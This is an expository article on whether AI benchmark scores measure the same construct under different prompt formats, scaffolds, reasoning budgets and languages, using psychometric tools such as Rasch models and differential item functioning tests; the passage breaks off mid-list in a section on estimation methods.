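# Measurement invariance of AI benchmark scores across prompts, scaffolds and budgets

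## What would it mean for a benchmark to measure the same thing under different conditions?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that evaluators give to AI models and score by a common rule. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. The published score is usually the average of a model's row, which is the share of items it got right. Most people care about the items only as evidence of an underlying ability or tendency, such as skill at programming. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, call this the construct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an alliance of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) to define the construct before they run any tests. One example in the guide is a model's ability to answer graduate-level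 science questions.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that going from a score to the construct it is meant to measure is an inference. They write a score as the sum of the model's real capability on an item, random error, and systematic shifts that come from the item's phrasing, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. Theories of human testing usually treat such influences as noise that averages out. For AI models they often don't average out, because an evaluator tends to run every item with the same settings and the same prompt style.

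An elicitation condition is the full setup in which someone tests a model. Changing it often changes the score, and the score alone does not show why. For example, when students are allowed calculators in a mathematics exam, their marks go up, but the long-division questions also stop testing long division. A benchmark measures the same thing under two conditions if switching between them may change the scores but does not change what the questions test.

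### What an evaluator can vary

Elicitation conditions differ in four main ways, and the most familiar is prompt format. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, has a "complete" version, in which the model continues a partly written and documented function, and an "instruct" version, in which it gets a request in ordinary language. Truong and Koyejo (2026) discuss this case in the *Data* chapter of their textbook, *AI Measurement Science*. The same model scores differently on the same items in the two versions, and they think the format changes which capability the items measure.

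An evaluator can also decide whether the model may reason before it answers. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 can give a number straight away, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and many models now have a setting for how much of it they produce. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that more reasoning generally improves results at a higher cost, but that the trade-off depends on the subject and is especially marked in fields such as advanced mathematics.

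Models that carry out long tasks need a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its context and turns its output into actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks under a standardized scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. As *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) points out, a score on a coding-agent leaderboard therefore describes the model and scaffold together, even when readers attribute it to the model alone.

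Even when the model and the task stay the same, a score can also change with the elicitation budget, which is the tokens, attempts, steps, time or money that the model may use on an item. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of its attempts. If the evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

These choices overlap in practice. Longer reasoning uses more tokens, and a scaffold usually controls when to retry and when to stop, so comparing two scaffolds often means comparing two budgets as well.

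### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

To say precisely what stays the same between conditions, one needs a model of how answers come about. The simplest in wide use is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960. It gives every examinee *i* an ability θᵢ and every item *j* a difficulty bⱼ, both on one scale, and sets

P(correct) = logistic(θᵢ − bⱼ), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. The difference θᵢ − bⱼ is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are simpler to compare than percentages. If two examinees take the same item, the gap between their log-odds is the gap between their abilities, whatever the item. If one examinee takes two items, the gap in log-odds is the difference in the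 items' difficulty, whoever the examinee is. Much of what follows depends on this difference, called the relative difficulty of the items.

The Rasch model also justifies using an average score to measure ability. Truong and Koyejo show in their chapter *Models* that, under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability in the responses, so knowing which items the AI model got right adds nothing. Among models in which success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, only the Rasch model has this property. Anyone who reports a plain average as a measure of ability therefore tacitly assumes the Rasch model.

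Real items are seldom so uniform. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination aⱼ for each item:

P(correct) = logistic(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)).

Discrimination measures how sharply an item separates strong examinees from weak ones. Take two items of difficulty 0, one with discrimination 0.5 and the other with 2. If an examinee's ability rises from 0 to 1, their chance of success rises from 50% to 62% on the first item and from 50% to 88% on the second. The same gain in ability can therefore change the log-odds of success by different amounts on different items, which makes it harder to infer a change of construct from unequal gains.

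### The definition of measurement invariance

The standard definition comes from the psychometrician William Meredith, who published it in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, restate it for AI evaluation. Let X be the responses, ξ the construct and g the group to which an examinee belongs. The test is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every response, every level y of the construct and every group. F is the cumulative distribution of the responses. In words: once we know how able an examinee is, learning the group tells us nothing more about how that examinee will answer. For elicitation conditions, put the condition in place of the group. If ability is given, the chance of each response must not depend on whether the model could reason first, or on which scaffold ran it. In the two-parameter model this comes down to every item keeping its difficulty and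 its discrimination from one condition to the next.

Under this definition, two groups can have very different average scores on a perfectly invariant test because one group is more able. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, insist on separating such real differences from differences in how the items work. When an item is easier or harder for one group than for another among examinees of equal ability, psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF). They have many statistical tests for DIF, and they also define several weaker grades of invariance.

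### Two ways to reach the same score

In an invented example, an AI model with ability 0 faces a recall item of difficulty −1 ("What is the capital of Australia?") and an arithmetic item of difficulty +1. Under the Rasch model, it succeeds on recall 73% of the time and on arithmetic 27% of the time, an average of 50%. If the evaluator lets it reason before answering, the average rises to 69%.

Reasoning might have added 1 to the log-odds of success on both items, which would put recall at 88% and arithmetic at 50%. Or it might have helped only with arithmetic, where there is something to work out. Recall would then stay at 73%, because reasoning can't retrieve a fact the model doesn't have, and arithmetic would rise to 65%. The average score is 69% in both cases.

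| | Recall | Arithmetic | Average | Relative difficulty (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 73% | 27% | 50% | 2 |
| Gain across the board | 88% | 50% | 69% | 2 |
| Gain on arithmetic only | 73% | 65% | 69% | 0.38 |

After the gain across the board, arithmetic is still 2 units harder than recall. After the arithmetic-only gain, the difference is 0.38 units, so the two items are almost equally hard. The benchmark now measures a different mixture of abilities. Without reasoning, it mostly separated models that can do sums in one step from models that can't, a distinction that matters much less with reasoning.

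In the across-the-board case, recall gains 15 percentage points and arithmetic gains 23, although reasoning raises both by the same amount in log-odds. Recall gains fewer points because it was nearer its ceiling, where the same increase in log-odds adds less to the percentage score. Someone looking only at the percentages could wrongly conclude that reasoning helps arithmetic more.

### One model tested twice

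In the usual human study, the groups consist of different people, such as native and non-native speakers who sat the same exam. To compare elicitation conditions, an evaluator tests one model, with the same weights, under each condition. Truong and Koyejo note in *Models* that nobody can ask a person the same question a hundred times and get independent answers, because the person remembers, learns and gets tired. A language model that keeps no memory between runs can give independent answers, provided that its sampling settings leave some randomness, so an evaluator can directly estimate its chance of success on a single item. In the example above, a hundred runs of the recall item in each condition would estimate the change with a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a gain of 15 points from none.

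The phrase "of equal ability" is ambiguous when we compare a model that reasons with the same model answering at once. We can say that reasoning made the items easier, since the weights are the same, or that it made the model more able, since the items are the same. Both descriptions predict the same responses, because adding any constant c to the ability θ and to every difficulty b leaves their difference unchanged: (θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b. An equal shift on all items can therefore count as higher ability or as easier items, and more data of the same kind will not settle which.

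Psychometricians met this problem long ago in studies that test the same people twice. *Looking for patterns of change amid pandemic period in students' evaluation* (Sarra, Evangelista and colleagues, 2022) describes Gerhard Fischer's solution, which treats an item given on two occasions as two "virtual items" with different difficulties. The model then represents a change in the person as a change in the item's difficulty.

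Analysts usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by making an assumption. One convention, which *A Rasch Model and Rating System for Continuous Responses* describes as typical, sets the average item difficulty to zero. If an analyst does this separately in each condition, the arithmetic-only gain appears as a 0.81 rise in ability, with recall at difficulty −0.19 and arithmetic at +0.19. Another option is to choose anchor items and assume they work identically in both conditions. With recall as the anchor, ability is unchanged and arithmetic is 1.62 easier. With arithmetic as the anchor, ability has risen by 1.62 and recall is 1.62 harder, which sounds absurd but fits the answers equally well.

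Wallin and Huang give an example in which three of five items function identically in two groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who mistakenly anchors on the fifth item will conclude that this group is 0.8 more able, that the first three items are harder for it by 0.8, and that the fourth is harder by 0.2. The analyst would then flag three sound items and miss the one that differs most. With either this anchor or a sound one, however, the fourth item is 0.6 easier for this group relative to the first. In the Rasch model, such differences between pairs of items are the same whichever anchor is chosen. They don't show which item in a pair has shifted, and they are zero if all items shift by the same amount, so finding no differences doesn't prove that the items are unchanged. For a closely related model, *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing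 Anchoring Items* (2021) reports that, with at least three items and very large groups, the common shift is the only thing the responses can't determine.

So we need background knowledge to help decide whether a new condition has changed the trait being measured or only the items. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites evidence that language models' moral judgements change dramatically when someone relabels "Case 1" as "(A)". Hardly anyone would say that the new label changed the model's morals, so it is natural to attribute the shift to the items. Opinions differ about chain of thought, because the answer depends on whether one wants to test the bare model or the system that people actually use. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faces the same problem when the language of the questions varies, because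 classical DIF analysis needs groups matched on ability, and the language itself changes how well models do overall.

### Scores, rankings and relative difficulties

Because the common shift is ambiguous, it helps to split the large question into three that have definite answers: whether scores, model rankings, and the relative difficulties of items change when the condition changes. Almost any combination of answers is possible. Let the model in the example be A, and add a model B with ability 0.5, which averages 60% without reasoning.

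| Effect of reasoning | A's score | B's score | Leader | Relative difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | B | 2 |
| Both items gain 1 for both models | 69% | 77% | B | 2 |
| Both items gain 1 for A but 0.2 for B | 69% | 64% | A | 2 |
| Only arithmetic gains (1.62), for both models | 69% | 79% | B | 0.38 |

If reasoning helps A more than B, A overtakes B even though arithmetic remains exactly 2 units harder than recall for both models. The ranking can therefore reverse while the items stay invariant, because A's ability simply rose by more. If reasoning helps only on arithmetic, B keeps its lead and a leaderboard would show no sign of a problem, but the difficulty gap between the items has changed. An unchanged score is also weak evidence of invariance. If reasoning made recall 1 unit harder and arithmetic 1 unit easier, model A would still average 50%, but the two items would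 have become equally hard.

Stable rankings are still useful. Sühr and colleagues cite a well-known result from image recognition, where researchers rebuilt the test sets of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet benchmarks. Accuracies differed considerably between the old and new sets, but the order of the models stayed the same. A stable order may be all that someone choosing between models needs, but it doesn't show that the scores measure a fixed quantity.

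The relative difficulties of items may also change differently for each model. Reasoning may help model A with arithmetic and model B with recall, so an item's difficulty in that condition would depend on the model. A shift that most models share is evidence about the items, but a shift in only one model may come from that model's training. Telling these apart requires item-by-item results from many models under both conditions, whereas two published averages are enough to show that a score has changed.

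## How can a change in what is measured be detected?

An evaluator who has item-by-item results for many models, with and without reasoning, can use two sets of psychometric tools to check whether the items still measure the same thing. In factor analysis, the analyst fits one statistical model to both conditions and checks how many of its parameters can be held equal across them. In tests for differential item functioning (DIF), the analyst checks the items one at a time. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, applied both approaches to mood ratings from Minnesota and China. The hardest step in both is putting the two groups on a common scale, which the analyst must do before comparing them.

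### Four levels of invariance

Factor analysis treats the score of examinee *i* on item *j* as a straight-line function of ability:

yᵢⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + rᵢⱼ.

Here θᵢ is ability, as before. The loading λⱼ is the number of points the score rises for each unit of ability, and the intercept τⱼ is the expected score when ability is zero. The residual rᵢⱼ, with variance vⱼ, covers everything else that affects the answer. If the items draw on several abilities, each ability *k* has its own loading λⱼₖ. The equation suits scores that vary smoothly, such as a model's percentage in each subject of a benchmark.

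Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, set out four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before. For two conditions A and B they are:

| Level | Requirement | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | λⱼₖ(A) = 0 exactly where λⱼₖ(B) = 0 | Which items go together |
| Metric (weak) | also λⱼ(A) = λⱼ(B) | Gaps between models within each condition |
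| Scalar (strong) | also τⱼ(A) = τⱼ(B) | Average ability across conditions |
| Strict | also vⱼ(A) = vⱼ(B) | Individual raw scores (disputed) |

Even configural invariance can fail when language models answer personality questionnaires. Lin cites work in which models' answers grouped mainly by whether agreeing with a statement raised or lowered the score, rather than by the intended traits. The average scores can still look human. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a model that always picks the same option can score near the human average, because some statements are reverse-scored.

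Suppose a benchmark has a recall section and an arithmetic section, and reasoning doesn't affect recall but changes the expected arithmetic score from 30 + 10θ to 50 + 10θ. Metric invariance holds because the loading is 10 in both conditions, so a 10-point gap between two models tested in the same condition means one unit of ability. Scalar invariance fails because the intercept changes. A model that scores 60 with reasoning has ability 1, while a model that scores 50 without it has ability 2, so comparing their scores directly would put them in the wrong order. Under scalar invariance this can't happen on average, because a difference in mean scores is λⱼ times the difference in mean ability.

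Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defined the two strictest levels of invariance and gave a real case where the loadings match but the intercepts don't. The data were the scores of 86 women and 71 men, all about 53 years old, on twelve cognitive tests. A model with three abilities and the same loadings for both sexes fitted well, with a misfit statistic (χ²) of 143.3. Meredith then required every difference between the sexes to come from the three abilities. This added eight degrees of freedom and raised χ² by 47.8, to 191.1. If the requirement were true, a rise of more than 15.5 would happen only one time in twenty. Scores on some tests, including one of subtraction and multiplication, differed between men and women in ways the shared abilities couldn't explain.

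When equalities are added to a model to test whether its fit gets worse, the χ² difference grows with the sample size, so with enough data even a trivial change in the items is statistically significant. An evaluator who can run an AI model thousands of times will soon face this problem. Wu and colleagues therefore use a rule from earlier simulations, which keeps the stricter statistical model if the comparative fit index, a measure of fit from 0 to 1, falls by no more than 0.01.

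In a 2000 review of research practice, Vandenberg and Lance called invariance a logical prerequisite for comparing groups. According to Wu and colleagues' account of that review, 99% of the studies that tested invariance tested loadings and 49% tested residual variances, but only 12% tested intercepts, a check needed before comparing averages.

Researchers disagree about whether residual variances matter. Many stop at scalar invariance, but Meredith argued that fair selection needs strict invariance. Suppose two models, tested in different conditions, both have an expected score of 70, and the pass mark is 80. About 2% of runs will pass in a condition where scores have a standard deviation of 5, compared with about 16% where the standard deviation is 10.

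The residual variance also matters for items scored right or wrong. Meredith models each answer with a hidden continuous score, and the answer is correct when that score exceeds a threshold c. If the residuals are normally distributed, an item with loading λ, intercept τ and residual variance v has discrimination λ/√v and difficulty (c − τ)/λ. Quadrupling the residual variance therefore halves the discrimination, even if the loading and intercept do not change. Meredith concluded that the item curves are the same in every group only if the hidden scores are strictly invariant.

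Even strict invariance doesn't fully settle comparisons between individuals. The best estimate of ability from a score alone is pulled towards the group's average. Sočan shows in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that people with equal scores from different groups have the same expected ability only if the groups also have equal average ability and equally reliable scores. If a score corresponds to an ability of 1 and the reliability is 0.8, the best estimate is 0.8 in a group with average 0 but 1.0 in a group with average 1. At a reliability of 0.95, the estimates are 0.95 and 1.0, which is close enough for most purposes. Evaluators of AI models can reach that reliability by adding items or repeating runs.

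### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their method in 1959 to compare disease rates, and psychometricians later borrowed it for DIF. The idea is to compare success on an item only among examinees of similar ability. The analyst sorts the runs into bands by total score, a run being one pass of one model through the benchmark in one condition. Within each band, the analyst counts right and wrong answers to the item in each condition. Here is an invented example with two bands:

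| Band | Right, with reasoning | Wrong, with reasoning | Right, without | Wrong, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 35 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| High ability | 45 | 5 | 35 | 15 |

In the low band, the odds of success are 35/15 with reasoning and 20/30 without, a ratio of 3.5. In the high band the ratio is 3.86. To combine them, the analyst multiplies the counts that favour reasoning (right with it, wrong without it), divides by the number of runs in the band, and adds up the bands. Doing the same with the counts that go against reasoning gives the denominator:

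(35×30/100 + 45×15/100) / (15×20/100 + 5×35/100) = 17.25 / 4.75 = 3.63.

A common odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Here, among runs of similar ability, the odds of success are 3.63 times as high with reasoning as without it. The usual significance test gives χ² = 14.0 with one degree of freedom, so if there were no DIF, a result this extreme would occur about twice in ten thousand tries.

On the delta scale used by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, the ratio becomes −2.35 × ln(3.63), or about −3.0. With reasoning as the reference condition, the minus sign means the item is harder without reasoning. ETS counts DIF as large if the absolute value of delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The standard error here is about 0.8, so the item meets both conditions.

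The meaning of the 3.63 odds ratio depends on how the analyst formed the bands. If each run is banded by its own total score, runs with reasoning are compared with runs that scored equally well without it, mostly from stronger models. The odds ratio then shows that reasoning helps on this item much more than on a typical one. If each model is instead banded by its score without reasoning and kept in that band for both conditions, the odds ratio also includes the effect of reasoning on the whole benchmark. Every item could then have a ratio of 3.63 without any change in the items' relative difficulty.

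### Logistic regression

An analyst can get more detail by fitting an equation to the answers on one item:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG.

P is the chance of a correct answer, S is the matching score, and G is 1 with reasoning and 0 without. The analyst fits the equation with S alone, then with G added, then with the product SG added as well. Each time a term is added, twice the gain in log-likelihood is the statistic for a χ² test with one degree of freedom.

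If adding G improves the fit, the item has uniform DIF, meaning that the condition changes the log-odds of success by the same amount at every ability. If adding SG improves the fit further, the DIF is non-uniform, and the change depends on ability. In the two-parameter model from the previous section, uniform DIF corresponds to a change in difficulty and non-uniform DIF to a change in discrimination.

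In the example above, with S = 0 in the low band and S = 1 in the high band, β₂ is 1.25 and β₃ is 0.10 (standard error 0.70). So there is clear uniform DIF and no sign of non-uniform DIF.

If reasoning instead lowers the number of correct answers in the high band from 35 to 20, perhaps by leading strong models away from the right answer, the odds ratio is 3.5 in the low band and 1/3.5 in the high band. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is then exactly 1, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that nothing had changed. In the logistic regression, however, β₃ is −2.5, about four standard errors from zero. Non-uniform DIF of this kind is hard to explain as a change of scale, because the stronger models do better than the weaker ones on the item without reasoning but worse with it.

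### Likelihood-ratio tests in item response models

Both methods use the total score in place of ability, and a total score is only a rough gauge, especially on a short benchmark. An analyst can avoid this by estimating ability and the item parameters together. The test goes as follows:

1. Choose anchor items, and give each of them the same difficulty and discrimination in both conditions. Let average ability differ between the conditions.
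2. Fit a model in which the item under study also has the same parameters in both conditions.
3. Fit the model again, this time with separate parameters for that item in each condition.
4. Double the gain in log-likelihood and compare it with a χ² distribution. There are two degrees of freedom if both difficulty and discrimination were free to change, and one if only difficulty was.
5. Repeat for the other items, with a correction for the number of tests.

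The result includes an effect size in logits, the units of log-odds. In the Rasch model, a shift in difficulty equals the logarithm of the odds ratio, so one logit is 2.35 points on the ETS scale. The ETS threshold of 1.5 points is about 0.64 logits.

A significant result doesn't explain why the item shifted. Meredith suspected that biased items usually depend on a minor ability that the analyst left out of the statistical model and in which the groups differ. For AI models, such abilities might include following an output format or keeping track of a long context. A scaffold that handles formatting would then make format-heavy items easier without affecting the rest.

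### When the same models appear in both conditions

The standard forms of all three tests assume independent observations. This is reasonable when each person takes an exam once, but not when an evaluator runs the same models in both conditions, often many times each. The assumption then fails in two ways that have opposite effects.

Repeated runs of one model resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent runs. Suppose the 50 runs in each cell of the example came from five models run ten times each. If the correlation between runs of the same model is 0.3, each cell contains about as much information as 14 independent runs (50 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). Lin calls the mistake of treating such runs as independent "pseudoreplication".

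On the other hand, having each model in both conditions provides information that an unpaired test ignores. Suppose 100 models each answer an item once per condition, and 80 are right with reasoning and 55 without. If the 55 models that were right without reasoning are all among the 80, then reasoning helped 25 models and harmed none. If success in one condition is unrelated to success in the other, we would expect 36 models to gain and 11 to lose. The totals are the same in both cases, but McNemar's test, which counts only the models that were right in just one condition, gives χ² = 25 in the first case and 13.3 in the second.

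A paired test on a single item still mixes up the item's own shift with the general benefit of reasoning. To separate them, one can fit a mixed-effects model to all the items together:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = θᵢ − bⱼ + uᵢⱼ + G(γᵢ + δⱼ).

Here γᵢ is the benefit of reasoning to model *i* across all items, and δⱼ is the extra benefit to all models on item *j*. Model *i* may also have a specific advantage on item *j* in both conditions, uᵢⱼ, for instance because its training data included something similar. Treating θᵢ, γᵢ and uᵢⱼ as random draws from a population keeps repeated runs from counting as new models.

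According to this equation, scores change if the average γᵢ is not zero, rankings can change if γᵢ differs between models, and relative difficulties change if δⱼ differs between items. Letting an item's shift depend on the model requires a further term for each combination of model, item and condition, and estimating these terms well takes repeated runs.

Lin also lists simpler remedies, such as averaging each model's runs before testing or computing standard errors that account for clustering, though the conventional version of these is unreliable when there are few models.

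### Which items stayed the same?

None of these methods can distinguish an equal shift on all items from a change in ability, so the analyst still has to supply a zero point for the δⱼ. In a likelihood-ratio test, the anchor items set it explicitly. Matching runs by total score in the Mantel-Haenszel test also sets it, because this implicitly assumes that the other items haven't shifted on average.

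A finding such as "30% of items changed" depends on the choice of anchor items as well as on the items themselves. Suppose a benchmark has 70 arithmetic items and 30 recall items, and reasoning makes every arithmetic item 1.62 logits easier but has no effect on recall. The 70 arithmetic items show DIF if the recall items are the anchors, whereas the 30 recall items show it if the arithmetic items are. If the analyst instead sets the average shift to zero, arithmetic appears 0.49 logits easier and recall 1.13 logits harder, so all 100 items show DIF given enough data.

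One common way to choose anchors from the data is to start with all items, drop those that show DIF, recompute the matching score and repeat until the list settles. Another is to test every pair of items, which takes ten tests for five items, and keep the largest set whose members all agree. Both methods rely on the stable items being the majority, or at least the largest group that moved together. That assumption is often sensible for an exam that a committee has checked for bias, where a few bad questions may remain. It is much less safe when testing the effect of reasoning, which might help with most of a benchmark. In the example, a majority rule would pick the arithmetic items as anchors and lead to the conclusion that reasoning makes recall harder.

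One could instead choose anchors on theoretical grounds, such as simple factual questions that require no reasoning. This choice is easier to defend, but it assumes something about what reasoning can do. Reporting a quantity that doesn't depend on the anchors, such as the spread of the shifts, also helps. In the example, the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.74 logits under all three choices of anchors.

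### Noise and ceilings

A quicker check is to correlate the items' difficulties in one condition with their difficulties in the other. No anchors are needed, because a common shift doesn't affect a correlation. But both sets of difficulties are estimates, and noise in either lowers the correlation even if the true difficulties are identical. The standard correction is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability in A × reliability in B).

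If the observed correlation is 0.56 and both reliabilities are 0.7, the corrected value is 0.8. One can estimate a reliability by splitting the models at random into two halves, estimating the difficulties separately in each, and checking how well the two sets of estimates agree.

Using the same models in both conditions inflates the correlation between the two sets of estimates, because the models' quirks add some of the same noise to both. A cleaner method is to correlate estimates from one half of the models in condition A with estimates from the other half in condition B, then divide by the agreement between the halves within each condition.

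Log-odds account for the limited room to improve on an item already at 95%, but not for a ceiling below 100%, which can arise if, for instance, a tenth of runs fail on formatting regardless of the model's ability. Suppose reasoning adds exactly one logit to the underlying chance of success on two items, and formatting errors then remove a tenth of the successes. An item with an underlying success rate of 50% before reasoning goes from an observed 45% to 66%, an apparent gain of 0.85 logits. An item that starts at an underlying 88% goes from 79% to 86%, a gain of only 0.45. The 0.4-logit difference between the items looks like DIF but comes entirely from the ceiling. Guessing on multiple-choice questions similarly distorts gains on hard items, because it sets a floor above 0%.

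Items that nearly every run gets right also provide little information for detecting a change. If all the runs in a band get an item right in both conditions, that band adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of the Mantel-Haenszel ratio. An item with a perfect score in one condition has no finite difficulty estimate unless the analyst makes a prior assumption about its difficulty. It is better to set aside items with scores near the top or bottom of the range, or to analyse them with a model that includes those limits.

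### A full application: the same questions in different languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applied a DIF analysis to two AI benchmarks, with language as the condition. It tested 102 models on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in eleven languages, and 103 models on Global MMLU, using 400 knowledge questions, each in seven languages. All were openly available, instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The models produced 568,900 answers in total.

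The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model for each language and, on MMLU, for each of six subject areas within each language. They ranked the items by difficulty in each language and used the quarter whose rank varied least across languages as anchors. On MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. They used the anchors to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one, then measured how much each remaining item's difficulty differed from its difficulty in English. They controlled the expected share of false alarms at 5%.

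| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of shift | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

By the ETS standard these shifts are large, equal to 2.7 and 3.5 points of delta. According to the study, the chance of a correct answer changed by an average of about 22 percentage points, and about 38 points for the items with significant DIF.

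These percentages cover only the tested items. If the anchors are assumed to be stable, the MGSM figure is about 36% of the whole benchmark. Choosing the steadiest items as anchors from the same data also leaves the more erratic ones to be tested, which probably raises the rate somewhat. Swahili raises the MMLU average considerably. It had DIF in 69% of tested items, compared with 21% to 27% for the other five languages, and the average without it would be 24%.

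Part of the average shift must also be noise, because the study averages absolute shifts, so random errors can't cancel out. If 95% of the models get an item right in both languages and the two sets of answers are independent, sampling error alone would produce an average shift of about half a logit. MMLU items were mostly easy for these models, which may be why MMLU has the larger average shift but fewer significant shifts.

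Statistical power could also explain an odd result for science. The study calls science and technology questions the most stable across languages because science and medicine together kept their order of difficulty better than the other subjects. Yet science and technology had the highest rate of DIF of any subject area, at 45%, compared with 24% for the humanities. Harder questions give more precise estimates, so a shift of the same size is more likely to be statistically significant.

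Item difficulties in different languages had an average rank correlation of about 0.50 on MGSM and 0.52 on MMLU. Discrimination hardly carried over between languages, with a correlation of 0.10 on MGSM. To check for noise, the researchers split the models in half within a language. The discriminations from the two halves correlated at 0.61, which implies a reliability of about 0.76 for the full set of models. Correcting for this raises the correlation between languages only to about 0.14, so noise isn't the main reason it is low. The researchers made no such check for difficulty. If its reliability is 0.9, the corrected correlation on MGSM is 0.55, but if its reliability is 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.83. These two values would suggest rather different conclusions about how much translation changes.

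Differences in discrimination are probably the most serious reason to doubt the DIF figures. A Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally. Small models are usually much weaker in Swahili than in English, so suppose their ability falls by 2. The log-odds of success then drop by 4 on an item with discrimination 2, but only by 1 on an item with discrimination 0.5. A Rasch analysis would show a relative shift of 3 logits, although neither item's parameters had changed. Discrimination evidently does vary between MGSM items, since letting it differ improved the log-likelihood by roughly 940 per language, compared with the 125 or so expected by chance from 250 extra parameters. Some of the DIF, and perhaps a good deal of it in Swahili, may therefore come from the drop in ability and not from the translation. The same confusion can arise with reasoning, or with any other condition that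 changes scores substantially.

The study's standard errors come from separate fits for each language, although the same models answered in all of them, so a paired analysis would probably have been more sensitive. Near-copies among the models, however, would make the standard errors too small. The results also may not carry over to larger models or, because both benchmarks are translated from English, to questions originally written in other languages.

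Model rankings changed much less across languages than item difficulties did. The study used the Rasch model in one language to select half the items, then compared the resulting order of models with the order on the full benchmark in another language. For models left out of the fitting, the median rank correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU. Someone looking only at the rankings would therefore have seen little sign that a large share of the questions had become easier or harder relative to the rest.

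## Can these tests be trusted with a few dozen related models?

The hundred models in the language study are a large sample for an AI evaluation but a tiny one for educational testing. An exam board tries out new questions on a representative sample before using them, and might have thousands of candidates for a paper of fifty questions. AI benchmarks have more questions than models. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 567 questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU with results from 66 models, and 1,000 questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with results from 72.

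Item statistics are much less precise than model scores, because each model answers hundreds of items but only a few dozen models answer each item. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of coding agents on 500 tasks and estimated a typical agent's ability with a standard error of 0.14 logits. When N models each answer an item once, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 2/√N logits, or 0.37 for 30 models. The error is this small only when every model has a 50% chance of success, and it is larger for easy and hard items.

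The standard error of the change in difficulty between two conditions is then at least 0.52 logits, if the two sets of answers are independent. A shift must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. With 30 models, that is a shift of 1.45 logits, more than double the 0.64 that ETS counts as large. Detecting a shift of 0.64 logits requires about 150 models, or about 440 if the evaluator tests 500 items and corrects for the number of tests.

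### Where the estimates break down

Discrimination is harder still to estimate. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites the usual recommendation of at least 200 examinees for the two-parameter model and reports a fit with 15. The fit had not converged after 333 iterations, even with a penalty that held the discriminations near 1. Abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, on a scale where a 5-logit advantage means a 99% chance of success. The models were still ranked almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.986, so a plausible ranking is not evidence that the item parameters are sound.

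*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) provides more encouraging but weak evidence that item difficulties are stable. It estimated them from 12 models and found that they stayed stable when it left out one model at a time, but the two sets of estimates in each comparison share 11 models. If all the items were equally hard and every answer were a coin toss, the share of correct answers among 12 models would still correlate at about 0.96 with the share among 11 of them. Comparing estimates from two separate groups of six models would be more informative.

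The spread of abilities matters as well as the number of models. Human test scores often follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, and standard estimation methods usually assume one. A panel of AI models may instead contain a cluster of small open models and a cluster of frontier systems, with few in between. If an item's difficulty lies 2 logits above one cluster and 2 below the other, the weak models succeed 12% of the time and the strong ones 88%. Their answers are fairly predictable, so the evaluator needs about 2.4 times as many models to estimate the difficulty as precisely as with models that succeed about half the time.

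Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much these departures matter. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial answers from them, so that they knew the true values. They used three common item response models and compared four ways of fitting them:

- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities and finds the item parameters that make the answers most probable.
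- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many sets of parameters that are plausible given the answers.
- Variational inference replaces that distribution of plausible values with a simpler one that a computer can fit quickly.
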